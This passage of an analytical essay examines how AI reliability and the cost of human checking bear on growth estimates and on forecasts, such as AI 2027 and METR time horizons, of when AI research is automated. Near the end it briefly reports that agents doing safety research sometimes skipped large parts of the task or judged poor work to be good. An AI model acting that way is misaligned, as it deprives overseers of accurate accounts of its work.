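Another problem is that unchecked work adds nothing to output in the model. In the example with 1,000 units, 62.5 of the 625 unverified units do harm, and the other 562.5 are not counted as output. Even the work of perfectly aligned agents would add nothing unless someone could pay to check it. But in the earlier refund example, an unchecked agent cost less than a clerk when missed errors cost little, so its work had value.

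The model also overstates how much AI can produce with limited human oversight. Catalini and colleagues write that society's capacity to check work strictly caps the value AI can create, but their production function has no such cap. It multiplies human oversight and measurable work, each raised to a power. If both powers are one half and the number of experienced people stays the same, 100 times as much verified work raises effective labour tenfold, and 10,000 times as much raises it 100-fold. Once a type of task counts as verifiable in the model, agents can do unlimited amounts of it without using more of the checkers' time. The invented example has a 20-fold limit because each piece of work in it needs its own check.

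They also take the wage and checking budget as given, as they acknowledge. Courts that hold firms liable for their chatbots' answers would raise the budget, and a shortage of experts would raise the wage, so the net effect on the verifiable share is unclear. Finally, they assume that using AI to check AI creates false confidence because the two share blind spots. The Remote Labor Index's automated judge was far more lenient than people, which supports the concern about false confidence but doesn't show how large the effect would be across an economy.

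### Between half a per cent and explosive growth

The economist Daron Acemoglu's *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2024) gives one of the lowest growth estimates. He multiplied the share of tasks that AI would affect within ten years, about 4.6%, by an average cost saving of about 14.4%. He estimated that AI would raise *total factor productivity*, the output an economy gets from given amounts of labour and capital, by no more than 0.66% over the decade.

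Acemoglu then lowered this to 0.53% because some of the tasks are harder for AI to learn. In these tasks, the right decision depends on context and there is no clear measure of success. The reduction therefore applies to much the same work that Catalini and colleagues consider expensive to verify.

Acemoglu has no separate term for the time people spend checking AI output, but his savings figures account for some of it. They come from experiments in which people used AI to write documents or answer customers, so any time spent reading and correcting the AI's text reduced the measured saving.

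His calculation has almost the same form as the invented example. A 14.4% saving on 4.6% of tasks raises output by about 0.7%, and a 95% saving on 99% of tasks raises it 17-fold. The disagreement is therefore mostly about how many tasks AI will take over and how much it will cut the cost of each.

Both of Acemoglu's inputs are open to challenge. His figure for the share of exposed tasks that would be profitable to automate comes from a study of computer vision, and his figure for the savings is based on early language models. In *AI and Growth* (2024), Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel put other published estimates into the same formula and got a median of 0.68 percentage points a year, about ten times Acemoglu's result.

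Accounting for failed tasks can also lower an estimate substantially. Anthropic had estimated from people's use of Claude that AI could add 1.8 percentage points a year to US labour productivity growth. In January 2026, its Economic Index reduced this to just over one point after allowing for tasks Claude didn't complete successfully.

In *Explosive Growth from AI Automation* (2023), Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu argue that economic growth could be about ten times as fast as today if AI can replace labour across nearly all tasks. They reason mainly that an economy can build AI workers but can't quickly produce more people, so higher output would pay for more AI workers, who would raise output again. After examining nine objections, including regulation and production bottlenecks, they conclude that such growth is plausible but that high confidence in it isn't justified.

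Their conclusion depends on AI being able to replace people broadly, which unreliable AI might be unable to do. More recent work often starts from the same assumption. *The AI industrial explosion part 2 transition dynamics* begins by supposing that physical capital can suddenly do human labour, so that robots in factories can build more robots and more factories.

*Full Automation is Unlikely and Unnecessary for Explosive Growth* modifies Davidson's model and finds that partial automation could bring double-digit growth for decades before the remaining human tasks slow it down. Checking would shorten such a period of fast growth but not rule it out. If permanent checking limited the total gain in output per worker to 20-fold, output per worker could still grow by 30% a year for about 11 years before reaching the limit. With a fourfold limit, it could grow that fast for only about five years.

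## Reliability in forecasts of automated AI research

Research at AI companies consists largely of writing software and running experiments, and a computer can often test software without human help. If agents took over this research, AI could start improving much faster before it had replaced many workers elsewhere. The best-known forecasts of when agents will take over rely on how long a task they can complete 80% of the time.

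### From 15 minutes to ten years

*AI 2027*, published in April 2025, is a scenario in which AI companies automate their own research and AI becomes superintelligent in 2027. According to AXRP's interview *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), the scenario's dates were close to lead author Daniel Kokotajlo's median forecast when the team began writing.

To support those dates, *Timelines Forecast* (Lifland and Jurkovic, 2025) estimated when a company would have a *superhuman coder*, an AI that can do all the coding of the company's best engineer, 30 times as fast. With 5% of its computing budget, the company could run 30 such agents for every research engineer it employs. The definition covers writing the code for experiments but not deciding which experiments to run.

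The simpler of their two methods works like this:

1. Start with an 80% horizon of 15 minutes, which was Claude 3.7 Sonnet's in March 2025.
2. Choose the 80% horizon that a superhuman coder would need on METR's kind of task. Lifland chose ten years and Jurkovic chose six weeks, both in working time.
3. Estimate how long the necessary doublings will take, starting at 4.5 months each.
4. Add about four months for making the agents fast and cheap enough, subtract about one because companies have better models than they release, and allow for AI speeding up its own development along the way.

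A work year has 2,000 hours, so ten years is 80,000 times as long as 15 minutes. Going from 15 minutes to ten years takes 16.3 doublings, or about six years at a steady pace. Meeting Jurkovic's requirement takes 9.9 doublings, or just under four years.

Lifland expected a superhuman coder to speed up algorithmic progress by a factor of 8.5, while Jurkovic expected a factor of 5.5. They assumed that algorithms had accounted for half of AI progress in 2024 and computing power for the other half. If computing power kept growing at the same rate, overall progress would be 4.75 times as fast under Lifland's estimate.

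### Why 80%

The forecast counts an AI as successful only if it is at least as quick and cheap as a person. Lifland reasoned that an AI exactly as good as human engineers would succeed slightly less than half the time, because METR's task lengths are averages of successful human times, and an equally skilled person would often take longer or fail.

Current models' abilities are much more uneven than people's. Lifland guessed that a model with a 40% success rate in the time a human takes would reach only 45% to 50% if it had ten times as long. Such a model would leave much of the work undone, so he thought current AIs might need a success rate above 90%. He expected superhuman coders to be better at planning and correcting mistakes, and settled on 80%, partly because METR publishes that figure.

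The simulations keep the 80% fixed, on the grounds that changing the required horizon has the same effect. This is reasonable, because a very long 80% horizon implies high reliability on short tasks. On the Weibull curve described earlier, with k = 0.6, an agent with an 80% horizon of ten work years would complete 99.8% of eight-hour tasks. The standard is stricter than 80% suggests if the curve holds for tasks much longer than those METR has measured.

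### Allowing for the difference from real work

Lifland thought an 80% horizon of six months would be enough if the tasks were real work and the human times came from the best engineers. He raised this to ten years for METR's tasks, mainly because those tasks give clearer feedback than real work and because METR's testers were slower than a company's own staff. On problems from METR's own software, the testers took 5 to 18 times as long as people who knew the software. The 20-fold increase in the required horizon adds 4.3 doublings, or about 19 months at the starting pace.

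Lifland and Jurkovic's second method accounts for real work more explicitly. It starts from the point when AI roughly matches the best human on RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks that people get up to eight hours to complete. It then adds time for each remaining difference between those tasks and a company's work. The table shows the median estimates, in months of progress at the 2024 rate, including those of professional forecasters at FutureSearch.

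| What the AI still has to manage | Lifland | Jurkovic | FutureSearch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Month-long tasks | 18 | 16 | 12.7 |
| Large codebases | 3 | 3 | 11 |
| Vague instructions and no tests supplied | 6 | 3 | 18.3 |
| Several connected projects | 1.4 | 1.2 | 2 |
| A company's specialised work | 1.7 | 0.4 | 2.4 |
| Much lower cost and higher speed | 6.9 | 6 | 13.5 |
| Anything else | 5.5 | 3 | 14.7 |

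The third row matters most for reliability because an agent without tests has to notice its own mistakes. The estimate in that row is also very uncertain, as Lifland's 80% confidence interval runs from under a month to almost four years.

Jurkovic looked for evidence in METR's messier tasks, which more closely resemble real work. In February 2025, the best agent success rate on messier tasks that take people less than an hour was about 60%. Agents had passed that level on the cleaner tasks 15 months earlier, in November 2023. On longer tasks, the delay was seven months.

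The milestones for these gaps keep the 80% standard. No row includes time for raising the success rate above 80%, or the hours engineers would spend finding the failures.

### Kokotajlo's change from three years to one

In December 2025 the AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, replaced this forecast with the AI Futures Model. Its first milestone is an *automated coder*. A company has an automated coder when it would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. The model uses the trend in METR's 80% horizon to estimate how much effective compute an automated coder requires.

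AI coding then speeds up research, but only partly, because experiments also need scarce computing power. The next milestone depends on *research taste*, the skill of choosing experiments and learning from them. In this version, AI speeds up research much less before coding is fully automated, which is one of the main reasons its dates were later than those of the 2025 forecast.

In AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo cut the 80% horizon he thought an automated coder needed from three years to one because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him. This change shortened the required task length but kept the required success rate at 80%.

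Lowering the required horizon from three years to one removes 1.6 doublings, or about six months if each doubling takes four months. It also lowers the reliability that the forecast implies for short tasks. On the same Weibull curve, an agent with a three-year horizon fails on 0.4% of eight-hour tasks, and one with a one-year horizon fails on 0.8%. Even the one-year horizon therefore requires success on 99.2% of eight-hour tasks, whereas OpenAI's agents completed 35% of four-to-eight-hour research tasks, although those tasks are probably messier than METR's.

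Kokotajlo's median date for an automated coder moved from late 2029 to mid-2028. Lifland's moved further, from early 2032 to mid-2030, and the update mentions no change in his requirement. Much of the shift therefore probably came from new data and shorter estimates of the doubling time, which fell from 5.5 months to 4 for Kokotajlo and 4.5 for Lifland.

Even a constant four-month doubling time wouldn't produce a one-year horizon by mid-2028. Claude Opus 4.6 had an 80% horizon of about an hour in February 2026, and the 11 more doublings needed to reach 2,000 hours would take until autumn 2029. A lower projection, in a comment on the LessWrong copy of *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), extends a trend line with a 125-day doubling time and gets a horizon of only one month by February 2029. Kokotajlo's date therefore depends on the doublings becoming faster.

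### What a stricter standard costs in months

If horizons double every four months and the ratio between them stays constant, a stricter standard delays any given horizon by:

4 months × log₂(horizon at the lower standard / horizon at the higher standard)

Claude Opus 4.5's 50% horizon was 10.7 times its 80% horizon, a gap of 3.4 doublings, so the 80% horizon would reach a given length about 14 months after the 50% horizon did. The table applies the formula to the three curves described earlier.

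| Change in required success rate | Constant hazard | Weibull, k = 0.6 | Log-logistic |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% to 80% | 7 months | 11 months | 11 months |
| 80% to 90% | 4 months | 7 months | 6 months |
| 80% to 99% | 18 months | 30 months | 25 months |
| 50% to 99% | 24 months | 41 months | 36 months |

Someone who accepted Kokotajlo's one-year requirement but wanted 99% success instead of 80% would have to add one and a half to two and a half years to his forecast date. Requiring 90%, the minimum Lifland considered for current models, would add only four to seven months.

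These estimated delays could be wrong, because the ratio between horizons hasn't been constant, as METR's estimates for 2025 showed. METR still expects horizons at higher success rates to follow a trend similar to those at 50% and 80%, which is plausible over several years but hasn't been tested at 99%.

The doubling time could also change. If the first doubling took four months and each later one took 10% less time than the one before, the 30 months in the table would shrink to about 22. A shortage of chips or money would lengthen the doubling time.

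### A curve on which reliability hardly matters

Lifland and Jurkovic gave a probability of 40% to 45% to this kind of accelerating growth, in which each doubling takes 10% less time. With a first doubling of 4.5 months, the next takes 4.05, then 3.6, and so on. However many doublings there are, they add up to less than 45 months:

4.5 × (1 + 0.9 + 0.9² + …) = 4.5 / 0.1 = 45

The horizon therefore becomes infinite by the end of 2028, whether it started at 15 minutes or 15 nanoseconds. The required success rate hardly matters on this accelerating curve either. Under the Weibull curve, requiring 99% success on ten-year tasks instead of 80% would add about four months, compared with 34 months if the horizon doubled steadily every 4.5 months.

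There is a reasonable argument for some acceleration. An agent that reliably notices and repairs its mistakes could keep working for as long as a task required, so extending its horizon from one month to two might take less new skill than extending it from one day to two. But the argument depends on an ability that unreliable agents lack, and it doesn't justify assuming that each doubling takes exactly 10% less time than the last. Lifland and Jurkovic concede that horizons may never become infinite under METR's definition, since even people succeed less often on longer tasks.

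In May 2025 Lifland changed the forecast to treat the rate of acceleration as uncertain and to let the chance of acceleration rise as horizons grew. He also corrected how the forecast treated diminishing returns to research, and this correction had a larger effect. His median for the simpler method moved from August 2027 to February 2029.

The successor model has a similar weakness. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) points out that one of the successor model's 33 parameters, which controls how much easier or harder each doubling gets, can move the predicted arrival of the automated coder from 2028 to 2049. Changing the reliability standard in the table has a much smaller effect. The difference between 80% and 99% reliability matters to forecasters who expect steady growth, but very little to those who expect strong acceleration.

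### Software that an agent can test for itself

An AI company may not need an agent with a high success rate if it can recognise failures cheaply. Suppose an agent completes a programming task half the time, its attempts are independent, and a good test can identify the successes. Seven attempts then have a 99.2% chance of producing at least one success. The company could pay for seven attempts now instead of waiting two or three years for an agent that succeeds 99% of the time.

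Ryan Greenblatt explains in Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* (2026) why some software projects suit agents well. The agent writes a set of tests, then repeatedly changes the program, runs the tests and fixes what failed. A bad decision does little lasting damage because a later test usually exposes it. This approach works best when the agent can improve the software in small steps and doesn't need many new ideas.

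In March 2026 Greenblatt estimated that public models had a 50% horizon of between a month and several years on such tasks, around 20 times their horizon on METR's suite. He thought their horizons on randomly chosen work inside AI companies were a third to a half as long as on METR's suite.

Greenblatt's trials included two software projects that he thought would take people 3 to 30 years of work. The AI agents did what looked like 3 to 12 months of useful work on each. One result matched or nearly matched a large commercial program in some respects, but it had bugs, missing features and poor code. Greenblatt had spent an hour or two writing guidance, and sometimes had to remind the agents of their priorities or tell them to keep going. These are one researcher's impressions of unidentified projects, so they are weak evidence for a precise time horizon.

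Testing doesn't remove the gap between usually succeeding and almost always succeeding. Greenblatt expected the 50% horizon on these tasks to reach years or decades by the end of 2026, but the 90% horizon to be only hours or days. If the horizons were five work years and two working days, they would be 9.3 doublings apart, or 37 months if each doubling takes four months. The Weibull curve gives 18 months for the same change from 50% to 90% reliability.

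He also notes that a 50% horizon mostly reflects differences in difficulty between tasks. In that case, seven attempts help much less than the calculation suggests, as with the refund retries described earlier.

### Research that is harder to check

Greenblatt thinks that little of the work at AI companies is easy to check. The exceptions he gives include building well-specified internal tools, writing fast versions of precisely described experiments, and improving prompts when there is a benchmark that is cheap to run. Checking whether a change to a full-scale training run helped is expensive because it requires training a model.

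When he gave his agents an AI research task that required improving something already well optimised, they made about as much progress as a strong professional would make in a few days to just over a week. They were poor at finding good ideas and deciding which to pursue, and spent most of their time on small adjustments. When he tried to automate safety research, agents sometimes skipped large parts of the task or judged poor work to be good. Better prompts and software fixed some of the omissions, but the agents' poor judgement remained the main obstacle.

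The damage from such failures depends on whether anyone notices them. Suppose a company can run 100 large experiments a month and half of them fail visibly because of bugs. Fixing every bug would at most double the number of useful results. But if ten experiments finish normally and give false results, researchers may build the next month's work on them. A test that only checks that the code runs won't catch these false results.

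Greenblatt still raised his estimate of the chance of fully automated AI research by the end of 2028 from around 15% to a little under 30%. He thinks much current progress comes from fairly routine research, so fast agents with mediocre judgement could speed it up considerably while people supplied the ideas. This argument seems right about speeding up research, but it is weaker support for the claim that agents could replace all the researchers.

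### Measuring the speed-up directly

In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) are less comfortable than before with forecasting from time horizons. They call the method's weaknesses "huge", partly because nobody knows which horizon corresponds to an automated coder, or whether any finite one does. They now prefer to extrapolate *coding uplift* (how many times faster AI makes a company's engineers), and they also use AI companies' revenue as a guide.

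Some forecasters extrapolate uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up engineers' work, by estimating how quickly uplift minus one doubles. If engineers work 1.5 times as fast with AI, uplift minus one is 0.5. After three doublings it is 4, so the engineers work five times as fast as they would without AI.

Uplift is a better measure of reliability in practice because it accounts for time lost to failures. An agent that saves an engineer two hours of programming but needs an hour of checking and repairs saves only one hour overall. But uplift is hard to measure, and a past trend doesn't show that the need for checking will ever disappear. The full model effectively assumes that it will. AI Futures Project considers it unrealistic that people will always do some important coding tasks better than AI, so the curve for automated tasks in its model doesn't level off below 100%.

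Uplift and benchmarks have suggested very different rates of progress over the same period. A commenter on the blog Second Thoughts points out that, by the *AI 2027* team's own estimate, uplift had reached only 17% of what the scenario predicted by then. The team's headline estimate was that events were moving about 65% as fast as in the scenario, but the commenter says this mostly reflected measures such as benchmark scores and data centre construction. A reply notes that AI companies' revenue has since exceeded the scenario's prediction. Buyers evidently find the tools valuable despite their faults, but revenue doesn't show how much work still needs checking.

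The newest evidence is METR's estimate, reported in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026), that Anthropic is making AI progress about twice as fast as its historical rate. METR would not be surprised by anything from 1.3 to 3 times as fast. It guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the acceleration, which the forecasters convert into a speed-up of about 1.7 times. If the same share applied across METR's range, AI would account for a speed-up of between about 1.2 and 2.4 times.

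According to the forecasters, a speed-up of 1.7 is five months ahead of *AI 2027*. They all now expect a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 unless companies or governments deliberately slow development. By their definition, AI reaches this level when a company would rather rely entirely on automated researchers than have the world's best human researchers without AI. As recently as August, Kokotajlo, the most optimistic of them about speed, gave a 50% chance of this happening before 2029.

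If METR's estimate is right, AI research can speed up substantially without very reliable agents. If human time were the only limit on research, a 1.7-fold speed-up would mean saving just 41% of the time people used to need for the same progress, which leaves room for a great deal of human checking. A superhuman AI researcher would have to replace the other 59% as well, including the time people spend recognising bad ideas and false results. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz puts the chance of such a researcher in 2027 at a little under 50%, and warns that small changes in the rate of acceleration can move the date a lot.

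Fully automated research might not keep accelerating, because ideas get harder to find and AI's research taste has to improve fast enough to compensate. With Lifland's median settings in the December 2025 model, improvements in taste alone weren't enough, and each doubling of research speed took 20% longer than the last. In 38% of simulations, the doublings got faster. Such acceleration would be less likely if the AI often chose poor experiments, because they would use computing power that better experiments needed.
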